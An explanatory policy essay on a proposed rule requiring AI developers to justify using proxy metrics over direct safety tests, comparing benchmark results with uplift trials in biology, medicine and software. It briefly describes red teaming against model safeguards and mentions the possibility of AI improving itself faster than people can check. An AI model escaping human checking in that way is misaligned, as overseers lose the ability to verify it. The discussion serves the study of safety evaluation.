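# Requiring AI developers to show that direct safety tests are infeasible before they rely on proxy metrics

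## The proposed rule and the tests it concerns

Companies that develop advanced AI models usually test each new model for dangerous abilities before they release it. The results help them decide whether to release the model and what safeguards to add. Some of these tests assess the feared harm much more directly than others. For example, if the fear is that a model could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus, a developer can check the model's knowledge of virology with a written test. A more direct test is whether the model helps novices succeed in a laboratory, but this requires recruiting them, equipping the laboratory and waiting for weeks.

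Proxy metrics and direct tests can give different answers. OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. Yet *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in laboratory success between novices who had such models and novices who had only the internet. A repeat with newer models might give a different result, because Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

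A proposed rule for AI regulation, the direct-first rule, would require a developer to use the most direct safety test available for each serious risk. The developer could rely on an indirect measure only after showing that it cannot reasonably carry out the direct test. The target quantity is what the decision-maker needs to know, such as how much a model raises a novice's chance of making a pathogen. A direct test measures the target quantity, or comes as close to it as any available test. A proxy metric, or proxy, measures something else from which people infer the target quantity. Directness is a matter of degree, so the same test may be a proxy compared with one alternative and fairly direct compared with another.

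### From a named risk to a release decision

Testing of this kind starts from a named risk, such as biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe the usual procedure for a model that already exists. Evaluators work out the routes by which the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for those routes, and try to get the model to carry out the tasks. If it can, the company responds, for example by holding back the release or stopping training until it has dealt with the risk. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators who follow this procedure assume that a model which fails the stand-in tasks probably lacks the dangerous ability.

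Companies decide in advance what level of model ability calls for extra protection, and they call this level a threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. Similarly, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human intervention.

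These thresholds describe events in the world rather than test scores, so someone has to argue from the scores whether a threshold has been met. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will be decisive.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with its model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, illustrates such tests. The model scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions, where experts had averaged 0.221. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that the company had set as the level worth noting. Another test required the model to design DNA fragments that would assemble into viruses and still slip past the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on their orders. It met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Biology experts who worked with the model gave its help a median rating of 2 on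 a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means saving an expert meaningful time.

None of these numbers measures the chance that a science graduate succeeds in making a weapon. The company admitted that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold. It treated this model as though it did and applied the matching protections: automatic filters on conversations, controls on who gets exemptions, and security against theft of the model. It plans to drop the DNA test because it increasingly doubts that the results are "meaningful proxies" for whether the designs would work biologically.

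A company may still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to deploy a model at the High level only after it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on the safeguards, then advises OpenAI's leadership on whether deployment is safe enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model that reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and was released in September with stronger protections. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the same finding for its November successors. Companies also act on incomplete evidence. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out computer tasks, it activated the safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the product met the High threshold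 in biology.

Outside testers contribute to these assessments, but Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. The developer therefore chooses most of the tests, interprets the results and makes the decision. Such company frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

### The main kinds of test

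A **benchmark** is a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored the same way for every model. The virology questions that Anthropic used come from a benchmark called the Virology Capabilities Test. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the test has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, and models working without human help scored between 55% and 61% this spring. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the test covers practical laboratory knowledge and leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

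Evaluators can also give the model a multi-step **task on a computer**, along with software tools. In a common cybersecurity format, evaluators hide a "flag" in a target system, and the model succeeds if it finds the flag. Results depend heavily on the tools and instructions provided. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a class of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. So although a success proves that the model has the ability, it may fail only because the evaluators did not find the way to bring that ability out.

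In **red teaming**, specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help from a model, either to probe what it can do or to attack the safeguards that should make it refuse. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against attackers that adapt to the model's replies, gave them a fixed number of attempts, and counted the defence as successful only if every attempt failed. Red teaming gives a deeper view of a model than automated questions do. It also takes far more human effort, so it usually covers fewer areas and tries each scenario only once, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.

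An **uplift study** is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. It can take place in a laboratory or at a computer. In Zhang (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices worked on biology problems at a computer, and those with access to models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with the internet alone. Even in a laboratory, volunteers work on substitute tasks, because no one can responsibly ask them to make a weapon. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes laboratory studies of novices on "harmless proxy tasks".

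**Monitoring after release** observes what the model and its users actually do. No test before release can do this, but monitoring provides evidence only once the model is in use. OpenAI, for example, checks for misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra whenever outside customers use it with tools.

For several years developers could rely on proxy tests such as biology quizzes, because a model that failed one could hardly help anyone build a bioweapon. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how companies used this reasoning and why it was about to fail. Models now outperform experts on most of the biology benchmarks that companies used in this way, and METR concludes that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess the risk. A high score does not show whether the model's knowledge would help a novice in the lab, and the direct-first rule is meant to address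 that gap.

### The three parts of the rule

The rule can be put as follows.

1. For each serious risk, the developer uses the most direct test available.
2. A developer that uses a proxy in place of a more direct test (a fall-back) must document why it cannot reasonably carry out the more direct one. The documented case is the infeasibility showing.
3. Someone other than the developer judges whether that case is good enough.

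In the virology example, the rule would not require anyone to try to make a dangerous pathogen. The AI Security Institute notes that directly testing the ability to cause large-scale harm would itself be dangerous, so evaluators may need proxies, which they must validate carefully. The most direct test available might be a trial in which novices try to produce a harmless virus. A developer that wanted to submit only benchmark scores would have to explain why it could neither run such a trial nor rely on someone else's, and an outsider would have to accept the explanation.

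Developers currently have more discretion than the direct-first rule would allow. For some models that do not advance the state of the art, Anthropic may omit laborious investigations such as uplift trials because it considers them unlikely to change the assessment. This may well be a sensible use of staff and time, but that reason alone would not satisfy the rule because it does not show that a trial is infeasible.

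*Declare and Justify* contains the published proposal closest to the direct-first rule. Barnett and Thiergart would have developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and have third-party experts review the justifications. One such assumption is that a model must be able to do the proxy task to do the dangerous one, so a model that fails the proxy would fail the real task too. Regulators could require development to stop if the justifications were inadequate. Under this proposal, developers must justify whichever test they pick. The direct-first rule adds an order of preference among tests and requires developers to justify departing from it. A developer could therefore satisfy Barnett and Thiergart's proposal with a well-supported benchmark and still break the direct-first rule, if a feasible trial would have measured something closer to the target quantity.

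Others also support requiring an outside judge. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends independent assessment when the consequences are severe, the assumptions are disputed, or an institution's incentives threaten a credible review. A company's own assessment of whether its product could help to make a biological weapon plausibly meets all three conditions. Anthropic thinks the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into effect is likely to be governance by third parties, who would determine whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. It does not commit to following those recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. The rule does not specify whether the judge should be a regulator, a government institute or a private auditor.

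### The argument in five premises

The case for the rule rests on five premises, and the sections below test each of them.

1. Direct tests are more informative about harm than proxies are.
2. Developers who are free to choose will tend towards proxies that are cheap or flattering.
3. An outsider can judge whether a direct test is infeasible.
4. A fall-back with an accepted justification is safer than a fall-back without one.
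5. The gain is worth the cost and the delay.

The rule depends on some of these premises more than others. If direct tests were no more informative than proxies, there would be no reason to put them first, and the remaining premises would hardly matter. If developers already tended to pick the most direct test they could manage, the rule would change little. If outsiders could not tell a real obstacle from an excuse, the second and third parts of the rule would be weaker, but developers could still be required to run certain direct tests. Similarly, if written justifications did not lead to better proxies, the infeasibility showing would be paperwork, and a regulator might do better to list the acceptable proxies itself.

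The premise about cost also has to hold when the alternative is staged testing, in which a developer runs cheap tests first and more expensive ones only if the cheap tests are inconclusive or worrying. The AI Security Institute has piloted a version that starts with automated tests and leaves uplift studies for the last and most intensive tier.

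## What makes a safety test direct

Applying the direct-first rule requires a way to tell which of two tests is more direct. Almost no test would count as direct if it had to observe the thing itself. The psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote in 1936 that "all measurements are indirect in one sense or another", in a passage that Rehfeldt (1990) reprinted in *Directness and Measurement*. Even someone who weighs an object infers its weight from the movement of a pointer. For Guilford, a scale differs from a psychological test only because the link between the reading and the quantity is simpler, more obvious and more dependable.

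That difference is one of degree. We can call a test more direct when fewer and stronger inferences connect its result to the target quantity. An inference here is a step from something the evaluators measured to something they did not. It is strong if they have good reason to believe that the step does not change the answer.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), philosophers of science Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general point as M(F) ∧ A → I: measurements M on a set of models F support an inference I only together with some assumptions A. For example, evaluators might use a model's score on a set of virology questions to infer that it would do equally well on new questions of the same kind. This inference requires three statistical assumptions: the questions played no part in building the model, they are a random sample of such questions, and there are enough of them. To infer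 that the model would help a novice in a laboratory, evaluators need further assumptions, which adding more questions cannot justify.

Counting inferences is a poor way to judge directness by itself, because anyone can split one assumption into three. Medical reviewers give more weight to how strong the inferences are. Under GRADE, a method for rating the certainty of medical evidence, they compare the available studies with the question in four respects: the patients, the treatment, the comparison, and the outcome. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) explains that a mismatch weakens the evidence only to the extent that it is likely to change the size of the effect. Results from trials in somewhat older patients usually apply to younger ones. Trials that measure a substitute outcome, such as a laboratory value in place of survival, are a much greater concern.

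Reynolds (2026) gives a similar list for AI in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*: object, population, conditions, outcome and period. For a biological weapon, these mean which model is used, who uses it, what equipment and help they have, what counts as success, and what period is covered.

The target quantity needs to be specified in the same detail, or nobody can say how far a test is from it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. On that measure, a model that raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 gives the same fivefold uplift as one that raises it from 10% to 50%, though a regulator would hardly treat the two alike. The kind of user matters too. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors gain mainly information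 and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to turn the same information into a working operation. A trial with novices is therefore a fairly direct test of uplift for lone amateurs but a proxy for uplift to organised groups.

### Realism, rigour, cost and validity

Directness is easy to confuse with other good qualities of a test, and with its price.

**Realism** is how closely a test resembles the real situation. A virtual-reality biology laboratory may look convincing, but its users don't handle living cells, so evaluators must still infer that success would carry over to a real bench. The trial by Hong and colleagues was unrealistic in that participants worked in four-hour sessions on supplied laptops, with email and messaging blocked. It was still more direct than a virtual-reality test because the researchers checked physical samples.

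**Rigour** is how carefully evaluators carry out a test and how precise the result is. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can yield the same score every time and still leave out much of what it should cover. The laboratory trial had the opposite problem, because so few novices finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. This was despite the researchers registering their plan in advance, assigning participants at random and grading samples without knowing who had used a model. Because a test's rigour and directness can differ, GRADE treats imprecision and bias separately from indirectness.

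More direct tests often cost more. *BioTIER* (2026) describes uplift studies as testing the feared scenario directly but as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. However, a test's cost doesn't always match its directness. A team of virologists can spend weeks grading a model's written answers and still test laboratory work no more directly than a cheap quiz does. Tracking AI-generated fakes that already circulate online observes the misuse itself and requires no laboratory.

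The psychologist Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that **validity** belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. An interpretation can fail because the test covers too little or because something irrelevant affects the score. Zhang reports a likely example. Models helped novices on most of the computer-based tasks, but on one long virology task the groups scored about the same (0.534 with models and 0.582 without), probably because everyone had received the key scientific paper. Participants only had to read the paper, not find it. Like the other tasks, this one involved real novices, but it could not show whether a model helps them search.

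An indirect test can support a valid conclusion, as biology quizzes did when models still failed them. A test that looks direct still needs evidence that it is valid, as *Direct Assessment, Direct Validation* (1993) concluded about essay tests of writing.

These distinctions affect the first premise, that direct tests are more informative about harm than proxies. If a direct test and a proxy are equally rigorous and valid, the premise is nearly true by definition, because the direct test requires fewer and stronger inferences, which leave less room for error. In practice, rigour and validity often differ, and a regulator may learn less from a small, noisy trial than from a large, well-understood proxy.

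### Five relations between a test and a misuse

The second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), voluntary guidance for developers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies tests by their distance from the harm. An appendix lists five relations between the task in a test and the misuse that evaluators worry about.

| Relation | Example | What the result supports |
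|---|---|---|
| Close match | An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system | An estimate of how well the model would do at the misuse itself |
| Safe proxy | Helping a person to make a harmless agent that resembles a dangerous one | Nearly the same estimate, if the harmless version requires the same abilities |
| Subtask | Novices carrying out one difficult step of a biological procedure | Failure strongly suggests that the model could not manage the whole; success covers that step only |
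| Similar capabilities | Studying how models help in ordinary biology laboratories | A rough estimate that depends on the degree of similarity; for distant tasks, only a cautious limit |
| Simpler task | Science questions much easier than making a discovery | Failure is evidence of safety; success shows little |

For biology, NIST calls close matches and safe proxies "the most direct measurement". It considers subtasks and tasks that need similar capabilities second best, and simpler tasks often of limited use.

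Subtasks and simpler tasks are informative mainly when the model fails. If a model cannot help a novice keep cells alive, it probably cannot help that novice grow a virus in those cells, unless the novice can solve the problem another way. Success is much harder to interpret. Suppose a procedure has five steps and a novice with a model has a 60% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is only about 8%, so someone who looked at the steps individually would greatly overestimate the danger.

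How useful a proxy is therefore depends partly on its result, which nobody knows in advance. If a model fails a subtask, that can settle a question almost as firmly as a laboratory trial could. Staged testing makes use of this, but the direct-first rule doesn't account for it.

### A ladder for biological misuse

Suppose a regulator wants to know how much a new model, with its release safeguards, raises the chance that a science graduate without laboratory experience makes a dangerous virus. The regulator can rank the available evidence from most to least direct, with each step down adding at least one inference.

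**Observed misuse** is the most direct evidence. If investigators found that someone had made a virus with the model's help, they would be looking at the harm itself. They would still have to infer what the person could have done without the model, because a single case has no control group. They would also have to infer how many cases they had missed. NIST notes that there is little historical data on chemical and biological attacks. Such evidence would also arrive too late to prevent the first attack.

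**Laboratory work with a harmless agent** is one step less direct. Researchers can include a control group, so they don't have to guess what people would do without the model. But they must also infer that results with a harmless agent, willing volunteers and a supplied laboratory hold for a dangerous agent, a malicious person and whatever equipment that person can obtain.

The next most direct tests observe **novices working at a computer**, as in Zhang's study. The researchers still see how ordinary people use a model, but they must infer that someone who reaches the right answer on a screen could also do the work by hand. Many laboratory skills are physical, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that novices learn some of these skills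 better from a demonstration than from text.

With **written protocols**, the model writes instructions for a procedure, and experts grade them for accuracy and completeness. No novice takes part, so evaluators have to assume that a novice would ask the right questions, notice mistakes and follow the instructions. This may be a large assumption, since 40% of the participants who had models in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

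**Multiple-choice questions** also leave out the protocol. Evaluators must also infer that a model which picks the right answers to separate questions could produce the steps of a procedure unprompted and join them correctly. A model can sometimes answer correctly by eliminating implausible options, so NIST recommends using plausible wrong answers and comparing the results with those from open-ended versions of the questions.

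**Training compute**, the amount of calculation used to train the model, is the least direct measure. It involves no observation of the model's behaviour, so a regulator who relies on it must infer from the amount of computation that the model has learned the relevant biology. NIST considers such figures useful in some cases but imprecise, with an uncertain relationship to what a model can do and to the risk of misuse.

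A regulator who acts on training compute alone also relies on nearly every inference higher up the ladder. These inferences are not equally error-prone. Moving from a written protocol to a novice who uses it may well introduce more error than moving from multiple-choice questions to a protocol, but only experiments that compare neighbouring rungs can show whether it does.

Supporting each inference separately is also not enough. Reynolds shows that two sound studies may fail to connect because the first establishes something different from what the second starts with. Suppose one study finds that models with high benchmark scores write protocols that experts rate highly, and another finds that novices succeed more often when they have a good protocol. If experts had prompted the models in the first study, and human scientists had written the protocols in the second, the two studies together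 would not show that high-scoring models help novices, because neither would show that a novice could get a good protocol out of a model.

### Hard cases

A trial with a harmless virus is close to the most direct kind of safety test, but it is still a proxy. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the final laboratory product was an adeno-associated virus carrying a gene for a green fluorescent protein. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up. Participants carried out the procedure as separate tasks, never as one continuous process. In NIST's terms, the trial therefore lies between a safe proxy and a set of subtasks. The models also ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, which makes the trial a more direct test of what the models can do but a less direct test of the products that the public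 can use.

Some of these mismatches matter less than they seem to. A supplied laboratory makes everyone more likely to succeed, but uplift is a comparison between two groups, so the laboratory distorts the result only if it helps one group more than the other. That could happen here because, as NIST points out, models may help people work out the minimum equipment they need or find alternative materials. A trial that supplies everything cannot detect that kind of help and may understate the uplift.

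Computer security raises a different difficulty, because an attack on one system may not show how well others would hold up. NIST classes an authorised attack on a real IT system as a close match, which is right for the organisation that authorises it. If a bank lets evaluators use a model to attack its own network, it learns how that network holds up. A hospital that reads the results must infer that its defences resemble the bank's. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns many well-defended systems, so a single attack is a sample of one for that question. The bank's own result also goes out of date once its staff fix the flaws. Whether a test is direct therefore depends on the question it is used to answer, and a regulator that published a list of "direct tests" would have to specify that question for each one.

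The most serious difficulty arises when two tests are each more direct in a different respect. A developer with a new model may have results from a laboratory trial that used last year's models and benchmark scores for the new one. The trial is closer to the target quantity in population, conditions and outcome, but the benchmark is closer in object and period. Ranking tests by directness gives a partial order, in which one test ranks above another only if it is at least as close to the target in every respect and closer in at least one. Neither the trial nor the benchmark ranks above the other, so there may be no single most direct test.

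Medicine has faced a similar choice. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19. In the omicron variant, the part of the virus that the antibodies attach to had changed, and laboratory experiments showed that the drugs neutralised it much less well. No trials had tested the drugs in patients with the new variants. According to Guyatt and colleagues, the guideline panel decided that the original trials had become "very indirect" evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs. The panel gave more weight to laboratory results on the current virus than to trials in patients with older variants.

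This precedent gives limited support for testing the current model. The panel understood that the drugs had stopped working because the antibodies no longer neutralised the virus, which made them very unlikely to help patients. Nobody has an equally good explanation of how a higher benchmark score leads to success for a novice. So although an old trial may provide little evidence about a new model, that does not make benchmarks a good replacement.

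### What the rule could require

The simplest repair is to reword the rule so that it forbids a developer to rely on a test when a feasible alternative is at least as direct in every respect and more direct in at least one, instead of demanding the most direct test. This wording would not settle whether to use the old trial or the new benchmark. But a new trial with the current model would be more direct than either, so the developer would have to show why it could not run one before relying on either. The likely reason is lack of time, since Vaccaro and colleagues note that large studies with human participants can take months while models advance from week to week.

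If a developer makes that case, the rule could require both remaining kinds of evidence and an argument that connects them. NIST describes one way to connect them. Suppose a laboratory study has already measured the uplift from model A. The developer of model B can compare the two models' scores on questions about laboratory troubleshooting and infer B's risk from the difference. The comparison is most convincing when A gave little uplift and B scores lower than A. It is much weaker when B scores higher, as the newest models usually do, because the old study then sets no upper limit on the uplift from B.

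Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers use past studies to estimate how uplift changes with benchmark scores, then predict the uplift from each new model. They would run human trials only as spot checks and on models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set threshold. This is a sensible long-term plan, but the existing data are limited. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published evaluations, which cover different tasks and use different scoring methods. Four of them do not report how many people took part.

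A regulator could also decide in advance which respects matter most for each risk. Vaccaro and colleagues sketch a method that describes every task by 18 features and calculates how similar a proxy is to the real task. In their worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance that the proxy is adequate. The numbers are only illustrative, and the same formula would give a proxy with zero similarity a 68% chance of being adequate. Reynolds objects more generally to reducing such judgements to one score, because a single score doesn't show which mismatch is causing the problem.

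Written priorities seem more practical for now. For biological weapons, a regulator might require some evidence from real people and some from the current model, and ask the developer to explain how the two fit together. This would make the rule harder to comply with than its simple wording suggests, since a single test would no longer be enough. The developer's case for infeasibility would also have to be more specific, saying how its evidence falls short and why no feasible test would do better in that respect.

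## How far proxy results differ from direct results

Researchers can check the first premise, that direct tests are more informative about harm than proxies, by comparing both kinds of result for similar models. Few such comparisons exist, and none concerns an actual attack. In most, the proxy made models look much more useful to people than the more direct test did. But some proxies understated how useful models were, and several direct tests were too small or too slow to settle much.

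### Biology in the laboratory and at a computer

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public test of whether models help novices with hands-on biology. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. About half could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the rest had only the internet. Both groups received safety training but no lessons in laboratory technique. Participants received goals without instructions and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

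The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models more than doubling the success rate or cutting it to about a quarter.

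Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. The share of people reaching an intermediate step was higher in the model group for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

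Zhang studied 57 novices working at a computer with models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times, which is the fairer figure to compare with the laboratory trial's 1.42. The result also comes from few people, since ten participants without a science background answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, while the other 47 typically did one programming task each.

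On most of the benchmarks, the models scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models alone scored 0.492, while novices using them scored 0.253.

The gap between the two studies probably arises partly because laboratory work takes manual skill, which a chatbot conveys badly. But the results on individual tasks do not fit this explanation well. Growing cells depends heavily on manual technique, yet more than half of the participants without models managed it, and models seemed to help most with this task. Models did worse at DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right fragments and chemicals, and they frequently gave wrong sequences. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but they asked for the correct materials no more often. These are mistakes of knowledge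 and reasoning that a well-designed test on a computer could have caught.

The wording of the questions probably matters too. Experts write benchmark questions and include the details that an expert would notice. Zhang's participants could pass such questions on to a model. In the laboratory, a novice whose cells were dying first had to realise it, then work out which facts to report. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

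Part of the gap comes from the control groups' different success rates. When 55.3% of people succeed at growing cells without a model, even a perfect model could multiply the success rate by only 1.8. Zhang's control group answered about 5% of questions correctly, which left room for a twentyfold increase. The ratios from the two studies would therefore differ even if models were equally helpful in both.

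Forecasts of the laboratory result were also poor. Subject experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the model group to complete the main tasks. The researchers had planned the trial around higher figures, 18.8% and 40.4%. Both sets of predictions put the model group's success rate at more than double the control group's, but the trial did not show this.

### Medical advice from chatbots

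A much larger experiment shows where a model's knowledge fails to reach the user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of a patient's symptoms. Participants had to name medical conditions that might be relevant and choose a response, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

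When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group, which did not have the models, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The two groups of people did about equally well at choosing a response.

The drop occurred at two stages of the conversations. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. The user's first message was incomplete in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Second, users were barely better than chance at picking the right conditions from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were right.

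Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20%. The researchers then replaced the human participants with a model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did well on different cases.

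Bean and colleagues found that exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how people did. This is worse for proxies than a large but steady gap, which evaluators could correct for. If exam scores were always 50 points too high, they could subtract 50. However, some conditions had very few exam questions (six for tinnitus and ten for one kind of brain haemorrhage), so random noise would have hidden much of any relationship. With only three models, the study also cannot show whether exam scores would rank a larger set of models correctly.

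The experiment was itself only partly realistic. Participants earned £2.25 for considering up to two invented patients, and were neither ill nor frightened. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are now old. A person trying to make a weapon would also have months to learn how to question a model. The lesson that applies to biology is that a model can have the right answer without its user getting it.

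### Software and AI research

Software allows an unusually clean comparison because people and an automatic grader can judge the same work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, and a model passes if its repair satisfies automatic tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of human repairs that the projects had already adopted, so METR adjusted the models' scores for this strictness.

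After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. They would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed. Some were untidy, but others broke different parts of the program or did not fix the problem. METR cautions that the models had one attempt and, unlike a human programmer, could not respond to comments, so the gap may reflect how people use models more than what models can do.

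METR also ran a randomised trial in 2025 on how much AI tools speed up programmers. It had 16 developers, according to Fortune, and 246 tasks, according to a participant's account on domenic.me. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At the time, leading models could complete 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. Anyone predicting the trial's result from that benchmark would probably have expected AI to save time, as the developers themselves did.

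Similar gaps appear in assessments of whether AI could do AI research, which matters for safety because such systems might improve themselves faster than people can check them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 2%.

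Fable 5 looks much better on a narrower task. When the company Prime Intellect had models compete to speed up a training run, Fable 5 was among the best, although no model found a fundamentally new method. Results also depended on the choice of measure in *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which asked AI agents to turn raw language models into useful assistants. On one narrow measure, an agent beat the developers' own version by 89% to 67%, but across all the measures the best agent scored 23.2%, against 51.1% for the developers' versions. The agents had only ten hours and one graphics processor, limits that no company would accept for its own product.

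A third group of researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the original authors review the papers the agents wrote. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the reviewers rejected both. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the scores were 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents could run hundreds of experiments, but they gave up promising ideas because of poor data and stuck with unpromising ones. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers and one training method are also a small sample of AI research.

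These tests measure fairly directly whether AI can replace a researcher. They are a much less direct measure of whether AI speeds research up, since a model that never has an original idea could still save researchers a lot of time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers some evidence on speed. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of the company's agents on its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. Success in October varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The figures are the company's estimates and there is no comparison group, but they cover real tasks and recent models.

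### Proxies that understate ability

A proxy can also make a model look weaker than it is. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on an ARC benchmark, a reasoning test in which the model takes a series of actions. The official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions too. When evaluators kept the reasoning and condensed older material instead of dropping it, the same model scored 38.3%. GPT-4 Turbo's low first score on software flaws had a similar cause.

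Faulty marking has the same effect. OpenAI points out that tests in coding benchmarks are often based on one human's repair, so they can fail a correct solution that works differently. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where the grader rejected valid repairs for one of the 27 problems METR checked. But people had already screened that benchmark for overly strict tests, and other benchmarks may be worse.

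People can also get more out of a model by working with it than by asking a single question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, novices in Zhang's study scored 0.278 with help from models, while the best model alone scored 0.211 and the average model 0.107. Zhang attributes this to the back-and-forth between person and model. However, a few participants found questions from the exam posted in full online, and they could use a research tool with internet access, while the models alone answered in one go, so the result is weak evidence that novices add something of their own.

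For a regulator, the direction of the error matters as much as its size. Tests that overstate a dangerous ability cause false alarms, while tests that understate it let dangerous models through. The biology comparison suggests that benchmarks overstated how much mid-2025 models could help novices, so a company that added safeguards because of them was being cautious. A laboratory trial would have given it an argument for fewer safeguards. In medicine, overstating a model's ability is dangerous because its usefulness is the reason for releasing it.

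Even if direct tests are more accurate, requiring them would lead to more cautious decisions mainly where existing proxies understate the danger. In the clearest examples, ARC and GPT-4 Turbo, this happened because evaluators set up the model badly. A direct test will also understate what a model can do if the participants never learn to use it well.

### Where direct tests fall short

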